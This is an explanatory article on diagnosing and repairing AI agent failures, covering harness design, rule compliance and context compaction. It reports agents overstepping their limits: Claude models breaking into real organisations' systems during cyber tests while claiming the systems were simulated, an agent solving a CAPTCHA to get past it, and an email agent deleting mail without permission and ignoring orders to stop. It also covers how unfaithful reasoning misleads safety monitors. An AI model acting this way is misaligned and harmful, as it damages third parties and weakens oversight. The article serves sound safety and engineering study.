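In the summer of 2026, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning to explain three incidents it had found, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Each had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The prompt said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

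Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' reasoning often described the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the models believed. It also noted that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but warned that the number of cases was small.

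On 9 September the company revised this account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. Besides the configuration error, it now also attributed the behaviour to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which it had not yet studied in the same depth.

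Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run out of context and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in its reasoning at only three steps, about 1% of the total. Since the model could recognise the evidence as real, lack of knowledge does not explain the reasoning it wrote during the run. For the research model, the figures were 66% out of context and 31% while it was debating the question.

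The researchers also asked Mythos 5 at many points in the run whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but almost never by the time it carried the plan out. After a later compaction, the figure rose to about 40%. The systems were real throughout, so the changes in its answers came from changes in its context.

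### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

If a model acts because it believes something, changing that belief should change the action. Anthropic researchers tested this by going back to points in the original runs, editing what the model had just seen or written, and resampling from there. They used another language model to classify what the model did next.

| Model | Reason it gave | What researchers changed | Reruns that went ahead, before and after |
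|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real but belongs to the exercise | Added a record showing a long-established business | 69% and 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | The same | Added a notice that access is not permitted | 69% and 23% |
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Added signs that the systems are real | About 45% in both |
| Research model | The systems are replicas made for the exercise | Began its reasoning with a statement that they are real | 94.5% and 0% |

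Opus 4.7's explanation already described the company as real. If the explanation was accurate, more evidence that it was real should have made no difference, and evidence about permission should have made a large one. Both predictions held, and most of the remaining 23% only read information. The model's reasoning was a good guide to what would stop it, although it wrongly assumed that it had permission.

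Mythos 5's explanation did much worse. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the added signs increased how often it wrote that the systems might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the tool output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

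The research model's decision to stop in a single run, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be unusual. When researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

Another test with the research model showed that the setup still mattered. Researchers added an instruction explaining how to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had disappeared. The lack of such an option in the original task was a design fault, and the model's response to it was a separate fault. Correcting either could have prevented the harm.

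Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally. One tool turns them into short descriptions in plain language, and another measures how closely they match the patterns that usually come before particular words. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the first tool produced a description suggesting the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the tool can produce false descriptions. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, train a classifier on similar readings to find where written reasoning becomes unfaithful. Builders who rent a closed model cannot see its activations, so they must rely on reruns.

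The edited reruns have limits too. A model restarted late in a run still has its earlier actions in the context and may continue on the same course simply because they are there. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three turns separated the reminder from the action. Anthropic also could not check every classification by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

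Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. It compared the released Mythos 5 with another copy whose training continued from the same point but included more exercises in accepting limits and giving up on impossible tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy with more exercises averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. This comparison is close to the direct test missing from OpenAI's account of the goblins. However, Anthropic had also changed how it rewarded clarifying questions in the released model, so the exercises may not account for the whole difference.

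### How other models behaved from the same points

Anthropic then reran each case with newer models, starting just before the harmful actions. The table gives the approximate share of reruns in which the model did not go ahead with those actions on the next turn.

| Original run | Model from that run | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
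| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The newer models had to continue from another model's actions and had only one turn, so these rates do not predict what they would do in a whole task. Anthropic therefore did 150 runs of whole tasks in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. That was true in these runs, so it is hard to tell from them how the models would behave after writing the same thing in a real environment.

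This difficulty remains in later models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Compared with earlier Claude models, it also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

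In separate tests by UK AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute explicitly told the model that a real person was on the other side. In Anthropic's earlier reruns, one unambiguous line had stopped the original plan. The situations and wordings differed, so a statement that works in one run may not work in another.

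Milder cases have occurred outside these exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal effect.

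Independent confirmation of the September diagnosis is still limited. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Its October publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on an internal Anthropic report from August. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express).

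### Turning an explanation into a test

Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile because it takes very little effort and often suggests what to test. In the kettle run, one line about 3 April lets the developer narrow nine steps down to a single tool result. Similarly, Opus 4.7's comments about the company being part of the exercise suggested that permission was the thing to change. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

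It also helps to review the actions without the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The model's repeated claim that everything was simulated had made the actions look acceptable. With the research model, however, the monitor probably would have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm. A developer who uses a language model to review traces can run it once with the reasoning and once without, then look closely at the steps where the two reviews differ.

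The developer can then treat each explanation as a hypothesis and write down what it predicts before running any tests. For example, the reasoning summary might give the kettle's arrival date as 3 April, but when asked about the refund afterwards, the agent might answer that it made an exception because the customer sounded disappointed. These two explanations predict different results.

| Change, with everything else the same | If the date caused the refund | If sympathy caused it |
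|---|---|---|
| The tool returns "4 March 2026" | Late refunds stop | Late refunds continue |
| The customer sounds neutral | Late refunds continue | Late refunds become rarer |
| The customer has a different name | No change | No change |

The name change is a control. If it alters the refund rate as much as the other changes do, the differences may be due to chance. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests agents on the same principle. It changes the fact that should decide the action, adds irrelevant cues, and scores only the final action, not the reasons the agent writes. In the shop's case, the score would be whether the agent called the refund tool.

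Suppose the agent grants 16 late refunds in 40 unchanged runs, 15 when the customer sounds neutral, 17 when the customer's name is different, and none when the date is clear. Then the ambiguous date caused most or all of the refunds, and the agent was wrong to give sympathy as its reason. Even with no refunds in 40 runs, the true rate with the clear date could still be as high as about 7%, so there may be a second, rarer cause.

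The replay has to start before the agent writes its note about the delivery date. If the developer corrects the tool result but leaves "the kettle arrived on 3 April" in the context, the agent may follow the old note, and the date will seem not to matter. Changing the fact and letting the model reason again is also better than rewriting its reasoning by hand. Macar and colleagues found that hand-made edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

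If the refunds continue after the change, the developer should not reject the explanation before checking that the agent took in the new date. The new reasoning may still mention 3 April because that date also appears in an order confirmation elsewhere in the context. In that case the developer has to correct both places and run the test again.

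## Choosing which part of the system to change

Suppose the shop's developer has finished testing and found that the ambiguous date explains 24 of the month's 32 late refunds, and that the instruction to settle every complaint about a faulty product explains the other eight. The developer still has to decide what to change, because several changes could stop the same refund, and some take far more work than others or cause new problems.

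### Seven kinds of change

The times in this table are rough guides for a small team that already has a way to test its agent.

| What to change | Cause it suits | Cost and speed | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction is missing, vague or contradictory | Minutes to write, plus a little more input on every request | A longer context, in which the model may neglect other instructions |
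| Tool description or output | The agent picks the wrong tool, or a result has two meanings | Hours if the builder owns the tool, much longer if a supplier does | Other software that reads the same output may break |
| Context handling | The harness drops a fact the model needs, or buries it | Days | Keeping one item leaves less room for others |
| Control loop | The agent repeats itself, stops too early or never stops | Days, and sometimes extra model calls on every run | A guard against loops can end runs that would have recovered |
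| Check or permission in code | Code can recognise the forbidden action | Hours to days, and almost nothing per run | The check blocks legitimate exceptions |
| Another model | The task needs an ability the current model lacks | Minutes to switch, days or weeks to retest, and often a higher price per run | Old prompts and tools may suit the new model badly |
| Further training | A habit persists whatever the prompt says, and the team has many examples | Weeks, plus access to training | Other behaviour shifts, and the next model needs the same work again |

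Many repairs combine several of these. Yang and colleagues used an automated optimiser to adapt harnesses to small models. For an agent that looks for anomalies in sensor data, the optimiser built a simpler database tool, cut the number of active tools from more than 40 to seven, and added the database's naming convention to the system prompt. With Gemma 4 as the model, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 99.4%. The researchers also warn that each remedy can cause a different failure. For example, new tools simplify individual steps, but a long list makes it harder for the model to choose the right tool.

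For the 24 refunds caused by the date, the shop's developer should start with the lookup tool. Repeating the 30-day rule in the prompt would probably do nothing, because the agent already had the rule and applied it correctly to the wrong date. A line explaining that the tool puts the month first would be a better patch, but it would become false as soon as the shop hired a courier whose system puts the day first. If the tool returned "4 March 2026", the prompt wouldn't have to explain the format. The tool could also return the number of days since delivery, 47, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. Before changing the format, the developer should check whether any other software, such as a weekly returns report, reads the old one.

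A prompt edit is the right fix for the other eight refunds, because the prompt caused them. The developer can limit the instruction about faulty products to orders that still qualify for a refund.

The remaining options fit this case less well. Preserving the help article through compaction would help only if the 30-day rule had dropped out of the context, and the traces show it hadn't. Another model might read the date correctly, but it would still be guessing. Training could teach the current model that the month comes first, but that would take weeks, and the tool can supply the same information in one word.

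A date check in the refund tool is worth adding whatever the cause, because it stops the payment even if the agent misreads a date, follows a bad instruction or gives in to an upset customer. The check has to use an unambiguous date from the order database, or it could make the same mistake as the agent. If the developer adds only the check, the agent will still tell customers that they qualify for refunds it can't pay.

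### Mapping failed runs to repairs

HarnessFix, which Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, automates the choice of which part to change. They divide the harness into seven layers (the execution environment, tools, context, control loop, logging, verification and permissions), and HarnessFix can edit any of them.

One of their examples comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. An agent had to send someone a payment request. It had read documentation that listed the person's email address as a required field, but it left the address out. The call failed, the harness caught the error and marked the step as a success, and the agent declared the task complete. HarnessFix handles such a failure with four language-model agents, each with its own job:

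1. The first agent breaks the trace into steps and records whether each one succeeded and whether it changed anything outside the model. It links the steps to show where information went, such as the email requirement that never reached the payment call. It also records why the harness moved from one step to the next, and which file, prompt or tool definition governed each step.
2. The second agent works backwards from the failed result along those links. It picks the responsible steps and the layers involved, then merges similar diagnoses from different runs into one record of a recurring flaw.
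3. The third agent chooses repairs from a fixed menu, which the researchers drew from the repairs they found in open-source projects. Before it writes any code, it sets out which files it may edit, which it may not, and how the harness must behave afterwards. In the payment case, the harness must show the error to the model and must find a record of the payment request before it lets the agent finish.
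4. The fourth agent checks that the patch stays within those limits and runs it on a separate set of tasks. It accepts the patch only if the patch reduces the flaw without breaking too many tasks that worked before. It also keeps a record of rejected patches so that the system doesn't propose them again.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed with GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs. The "prompts only" version could change only the harness's prompts. Meta-Harness, the strongest automated competitor, rewrites harness code using earlier versions, their scores and their traces.

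| Benchmark (test tasks) | Original harness | HarnessFix, prompts only | Meta-Harness | HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, research questions (60) | 43.3 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair (100) | 45.3 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| AppWorld, simulated apps (90) | 36.7 | 37.4 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, command-line work (34) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 23.5 | 26.5 |

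Prompt changes alone produced 40% of the full gain on GAIA, 25% on software repair and about 11% on each of the other two benchmarks. Better prompt-writing might not have helped much, since GEPA, a system designed specifically to optimise prompts, did no better on three of the four benchmarks and only one point better on the fourth. When the researchers removed the menu of repairs and let the agent edit the harness, including its code, as it liked, the scores fell to within about a point of the prompts-only version.

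HarnessFix's lead over Meta-Harness is less certain. On Terminal-Bench it is one task out of 34. The paper reports p-values between 0.00024 and 0.00049 for HarnessFix's lead over its competitors. The lower figure equals 1/2¹², the chance of getting 12 heads in 12 coin tosses, and 12 matches the total number of runs, with three on each of four benchmarks. Repeated runs on the same tasks aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. However, Meta-Harness needed 64% to 101% more tokens than HarnessFix to produce its harnesses.

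Some of the repairs appear to be specific to one model. HarnessFix repaired the GAIA harness using GPT-5 mini's failures, and four other models gained 5.5 to 9.5 points when run with that repaired harness. The same four models gained 14.5 to 17.7 points in the main experiment, where HarnessFix seems to have worked from each model's own failures.

### Whether a recurring failure points to the harness

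*ECDYSIS* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harness change. One is a harness-level repair, which corrects a fault in the harness itself. In one simulated shop, this meant correcting a harness message that incorrectly indicated the agent could still cancel an order after changing its items. The cancellation tool always rejected such requests.

A model-specific accommodation makes up for a weakness in the current model. In the same shop, an agent refunded a customer to a gift card. The customer had not said where the money should go, and the benchmark's correct answer was the original payment method. The automated repair blocked every refund to a gift card, although the shop's policy allowed them when customers asked.

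Ecdysis, the system described in the paper, tests a rule for distinguishing harness faults from model errors. If a failure recurs across different tasks, the harness is probably at fault, and if it occurs in only one task, the model may have made a one-off error. The system collects all the failures from a round of training tasks, groups similar ones, and prioritises groups that include at least two tasks. In the full version, three language-model agents then discuss what caused each group of failures and what a repair might break. A fourth decides on the plan before a coding agent edits anything.

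The researchers compared this with a method that repairs each failure separately. All the methods started from the same hand-tuned harness, which had an accuracy of 60.2%, and learned from the failures of a small model, Qwen3-8B. The accuracy figures are averages over five models and three sets of unseen tasks.

| Method | Changes that accommodated the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repair each failure separately | 60.0% | 58.7% |
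| Group recurring failures | 75.6% | 64.6% |
| Group them, then discuss the cause | 45.5% | 69.6% |

On its own, the rule therefore led to more accommodation, probably because all the tasks shared a model and a harness, so a weakness in the model could also recur in every task. In the kettle case, the agent would misread the dates of toasters and lamps too, and the repetition would not show whether the model or the tool caused the error. An isolated failure can also come from the harness, as the bug in Claude Code's idle sessions did.

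Changing either the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed is more informative. The harness is the more likely cause if models from several makers fail at the same step in it, while the model is the more likely cause if it fails at that step in several harnesses. Recurrence is still a good way to decide which failures to investigate first, and grouping failures cut the cost of improving the retail harness from $8.48 to $2.49 without the discussion, or to $5.76 with it.

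The percentages for accommodation are approximate. They come from a small number of changes (75.6% would be 31 out of 41), and the five experts who classified them all co-wrote the paper. Accommodation is not always harmful. The method with the most accommodation was still more accurate than repairing each failure separately. A builder who expects to keep the same model for a year may reasonably accept a repair that suits only that model, if it doesn't stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

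### How much the model and the harness matter

If a failure seems to come from the model, the obvious remedy is to switch to a better one. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks that they built with more than 250 industry experts. With every model running in the same harness, OpenClaw, the share of tasks completed in full ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a gap of 16.8 percentage points. Changing the harness made less difference. GPT-5.5's results varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 points across three. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness.

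That ratio depends on which models and harnesses were compared. The 12 models included some much weaker ones, while all the harnesses were competitive products. A range also tends to widen as the number of items grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 3.26 standard deviations for 12 items, 2.33 for five and 1.69 for three. Dividing the observed ranges by these numbers gives standard deviations of about 5.2 points for the models, 2.1 for GPT-5.5's harnesses and 4.3 for Claude Opus 4.7's. This adjustment is crude, because the models and harnesses were not random samples, but it makes the advantage of changing the model look much smaller for Claude Opus 4.7.

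A team that already uses a strong model may gain as much from a new harness as from a new model. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. Within OpenClaw, replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 raised the completion rate by 6.0 points.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more combinations. They ran five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added two pairings of a model with its own company's harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In a simpler harness called PI, Claude Opus 5 solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. A team that chose between the two models using the OpenHands results would therefore pick the weaker model for PI.

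The scores for the five models and four harnesses let us calculate the average gap between the best and worst result when only the model or only the harness changes.

| Benchmark | Average gap between models in the same harness | Average gap between harnesses with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench, general computer tasks | 10.7 points | 9.3 points |
| ALE-CLI, professional tasks | 10.5 points | 10.1 points |
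| Terminal-Bench 4, hard command-line tasks | 49.2 points | 14.6 points |

On ALE-CLI, the part of Agents' Last Exam that runs on Linux, the harness mattered about as much as the model when five fairly strong models were tested. On the hardest benchmark the model mattered far more, because DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at most six of the 63 tasks in any harness. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

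They also compared traces to see why the same model did well in one harness and badly in another. In the ten pairs of runs they examined most closely, the agents received 192 signals of a problem, and in 180 cases the model began responding without a prompt from the harness. When the model diagnosed the problem or made a targeted correction, it usually succeeded. The difference in performance often depended on whether the model received the error in a form it could use.

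In two runs of the same task, for example, the model Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and both times it started an image editor with a command that never finished. One run used the PI harness, which puts no time limit on commands by default, so the run waited until the task's 40-minute deadline and failed. The other used openJiuwen, which stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then found that its script never closed the editor, checked the image and completed the task in 11 minutes. This success was partly luck, because the stalled command had already saved the image.

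A harness can also stop a run too soon. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action, which happened 55 times. In 48 of those runs, Kimi K3 had kept calling the editing tool without a required argument. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. The model did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

Both sets of results make sense if recovery requires the harness to return an error and the model to correct it. Suppose a good harness returns 95% of errors clearly and a slightly worse one returns 90%. A model that can correct 80% of the errors returned to it will recover from 76% of all errors in the first harness and 72% in the second. A model that can correct only 20% will recover from 19% and 18%. When both harnesses are good, the choice of model therefore matters much more than the choice of harness. But if a harness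 returns nothing when a command stalls, even the best model can't recover from those failures.

Before paying for a stronger model, a developer should therefore search the traces for errors that never reached the current model. Yang and colleagues found that this kind of work can help considerably but has limits. On a task that involved checking budget requests, adapting the harness raised Gemma 4's score from 75.0% to 98.3%. This was slightly above a frontier model's 97.3%, at 8% of that model's cost per task. Ministral 3, a weaker model, scored zero on two other tasks both before and after its harness was adapted.

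### Stating a limit and enforcing it

A limit in the prompt is part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. It makes a forbidden action less likely, but agents often break such limits. When the limit is in code, the harness or the tool checks the call the model proposes and blocks it if it breaks the rule, however the model arrived at it.

For Gemma 4's budget task, the optimiser wrote a hook, a small program that the harness runs before or after a tool call. If the agent tries to send a message identical to the last one it sent to the same person, the hook blocks the message and returns an instruction to move on or finish. The hook ended a loop, but it would also block a reminder that a manager had legitimately asked the agent to resend.

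The blanket ban on gift-card refunds had the same kind of drawback. To estimate it for the kettle rule, take the 600 late requests in the shop's logs and suppose that managers had approved exceptions for another 20 customers. A date-only check would stop all 32 wrong refunds, along with 20 that the shop had promised to pay. The developer can avoid this by having the tool check the order database for an approval. The agent must not be able to create that approval itself, or a customer could talk it into granting one.

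Narrow rules are less likely to block legitimate actions. In *ECDYSIS*, an airline agent used the tool for changing a customer's luggage to look up a booking. It submitted the numbers already on record, which left the booking unchanged but added an entry to the payment history that could affect a later refund. The repair blocks the call only when every number matches the current booking, and directs the agent to the lookup tool instead.

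The message a tool returns with a refusal also affects what the agent does next. If the refund tool returns only "error", the agent may try again or tell the customer that the money is on its way. A message such as "Order delivered 47 days ago; limit is 30; no approved exception" lets the agent explain the decision.

Code can enforce only rules it can check. It can compare a date with a limit or look for an approval, but it can't easily determine whether a complaint is sincere or an apology amounts to a promise of money. The shop could ask a second language model to judge such cases, but that model can also be wrong. For decisions that need judgement, the developer can put guidance in the prompt and have a person approve any payment that would be hard to reverse.

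Automatic prompts from the harness have a similar weakness. When a model stops without declaring its task complete, openJiuwen sends it a message to continue. In one task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. After two of these messages, it installed speech-recognition software, passed the audio version and finished the task. In PI and another harness, it had stopped at the CAPTCHA and scored zero. The run that got past the safeguard scored higher on the benchmark, but many companies would prefer the agent to stop. Li and colleagues recommend giving the model a way to report that a step needs a person, and using a harness that does not override the report.

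### When the permission screen is the problem

Even a permission check that works as designed can allow something the user did not intend, if the user misunderstood what they were permitting. In September 2026, Meta's Muse reportedly accepted an offer under an "Always" permission. The word "Always" does not by itself make clear which actions are covered, and someone who chooses it to avoid repeated questions about routine messages may not expect it to cover agreeing to buy or sell something.

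To find the cause in such a case, an investigator needs to know what the screen said when the user chose the setting, what the user understood it to mean, and which actions the company's software recorded as allowed. If the recorded permission covered only messages, the permission check failed. If it also covered accepting offers but the screen did not make this clear, the company should change the screen. It could name each action the setting covers, set a spending limit, and ask again before the agent commits the user to a deal. Telling the model to be more careful with offers might make the mistake rarer, but the next user would still see the same unclear choice.

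## Why agents lose or break instructions in the prompt

Code can't check everything a company wants from its agent, so many rules remain text in a prompt. Suppose the shop's developer adds the line "Never refund an order more than 30 days after delivery", and the agent grants another late refund the following week. Repeating the line in capital letters might help, depending on why the first copy didn't prevent the refund.

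| What happened to the rule | What the trace shows | Test that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The harness dropped it | The input at the refund step lacks the rule, though an earlier input contained it | Put the rule back where it was and replay from that step |
| It was one of too many | The rule is present, and the agent misses different rules in different runs | Delete instructions that have no bearing on refunds |
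| It was far back in the context | The agent obeys early in a conversation and stops later, with the rule still in the input | Keep the rule and the request, and cut the turns between them |
| Something contradicted it | The agent follows another instruction or a tool result | Remove or correct that item and leave the rest alone |
| A trained habit opposed it | Nothing in the input favours the action | Use a short, neutral prompt without the rule and see whether the habit still appears |
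| It was too vague | The agent applies the rule, but not as the developer meant it | Ask colleagues to decide the case from the wording alone |
| The model broke it | The rule is present, clear and unopposed, and the reasoning may even mention it | Put the rule directly before the request in a minimal prompt and see whether the agent still breaks it |

Repeating the rule at the end of the context is a poor first test. It can help whether the rule was dropped, the prompt was crowded or the conversation was long, so a success doesn't show which was the problem.

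### Rules that compaction removes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used the open-source agent OpenClaw on her real inbox, after weeks of using it on a small test inbox without trouble. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent began to trash and archive hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was working on.

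Yue said that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent then "lost my original instruction". This is her inference, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to her. She had not ruled out another cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

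Compaction also can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, unless it happened again after she sent those messages. OpenClaw may have held them back until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have received them and continued. The model's exact inputs at the first deletion and the next few steps would show whether the rule was still there and whether her messages arrived. The agent's own account doesn't help, because Yue's question about whether it remembered the rule had just told it what the rule was when it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it".

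Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on this incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

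The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). The difference fits Yue's explanation, although it doesn't prove the same thing happened to her.

The researchers then repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and inboxes. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Compaction may have caused other errors besides losing the rule. In one session the paper describes, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions. A developer who restores a lost rule should therefore read the rest of the summary too.

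In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed 15 rules in long conversations, compacted the conversations, and checked which rules remained. On average, the methods kept 17% of the rules. Most of the summarizing models were small or open-weight, but GPT-5.4-mini was unreliable too, keeping 98% of the rules in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Rules survived more often when they came late in the conversation or the conversation was short. Wording helped a little. In conversations with many tool calls, one compaction method kept 9.1% of plainly worded rules and 24.1% of rules that the user said were important and applied to the whole session.

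More capable agents also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied frontier agents on long, realistic tasks. On average, about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction, and about two in three after the tenth. The agents tended to keep information they could reread from disk and to lose some of the rules they could not.

A harness can avoid the problem by storing rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting rule into a list, and add that list to the context after compaction. The list captured more than 90% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Sending the full system prompt with every request gives similar protection to the rules in it, but not to a rule that a customer states halfway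 through a conversation or that the agent reads in a help article.

### Too many instructions at once

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context because the prompt contains many other rules. In a 2025 study, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models from seven providers to write text that included between 10 and 500 given keywords. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports that the strongest models performed well up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply.

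Eliav tested the same idea with newer models and more varied rules. Five models wrote short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules. These covered length, paragraph count, the first word, the closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often three of the models followed every rule in an essay. Each figure is based on 160 essays.

| Rules at once | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
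|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

If a model follows each rule independently with probability p, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ, so part of this fall would occur even if p stayed constant. Claude Sonnet 5's 75.0% at 20 rules implies that p is about 98.6%. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in 0.75², or 56%, of essays. It did so in only 23.8%, which implies about 96.5% per rule, so adding rules also made each one less likely to be followed. The test itself may explain some of that, because the model has to fit dozens of required words into an essay of limited length.

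These scores probably overstate the problem for a support agent, because every rule applied to every essay, while most lines in a shop's system prompt don't apply to most requests. To check whether a prompt is overcrowded, a developer can count the rules that apply to a single request, then measure how often the agent follows each one and how often it follows all of them.

The limit also depends on the kind of rule. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on harder rules, such as never using a certain letter, and gave them between one and 12 at a time. GPT-5.5 did best, but once there were seven rules, it followed all of them in fewer than half of its texts. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Asking a model to plan before writing made no difference. Letting it correct its own text, or taking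 the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two rules.

Models also perform poorly on material from real agents. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes AgentIF, a benchmark that takes system prompts and user requests from actual agent applications. The best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of these prompts and requests. Models had the most trouble with tool descriptions and complicated sets of conditions.

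Moving rules to another part of the prompt does not reliably improve compliance. Eliav found that moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Formatting the rules as a bulleted list with headings gave no consistent advantage over plain text.

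### Rules far back in a long conversation

*Instruction Capacity* concludes from earlier research that compliance also falls as the input gets longer and as a dialogue goes on. The decline can be quick, as when Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 about scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

An agent may break an instruction because the model fails to find it in the prompt. Eliav tested how well models find facts in long text, using an invented encyclopedia so that they could answer only from the text provided. All five models answered almost perfectly with up to 64,000 tokens of text. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% of questions correctly, depending on the text's format. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 38% on plain text at 128,000 tokens but stayed above 80% in the other formats. The questions tested recall of facts, not obedience, but following an instruction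 also depends on finding it.

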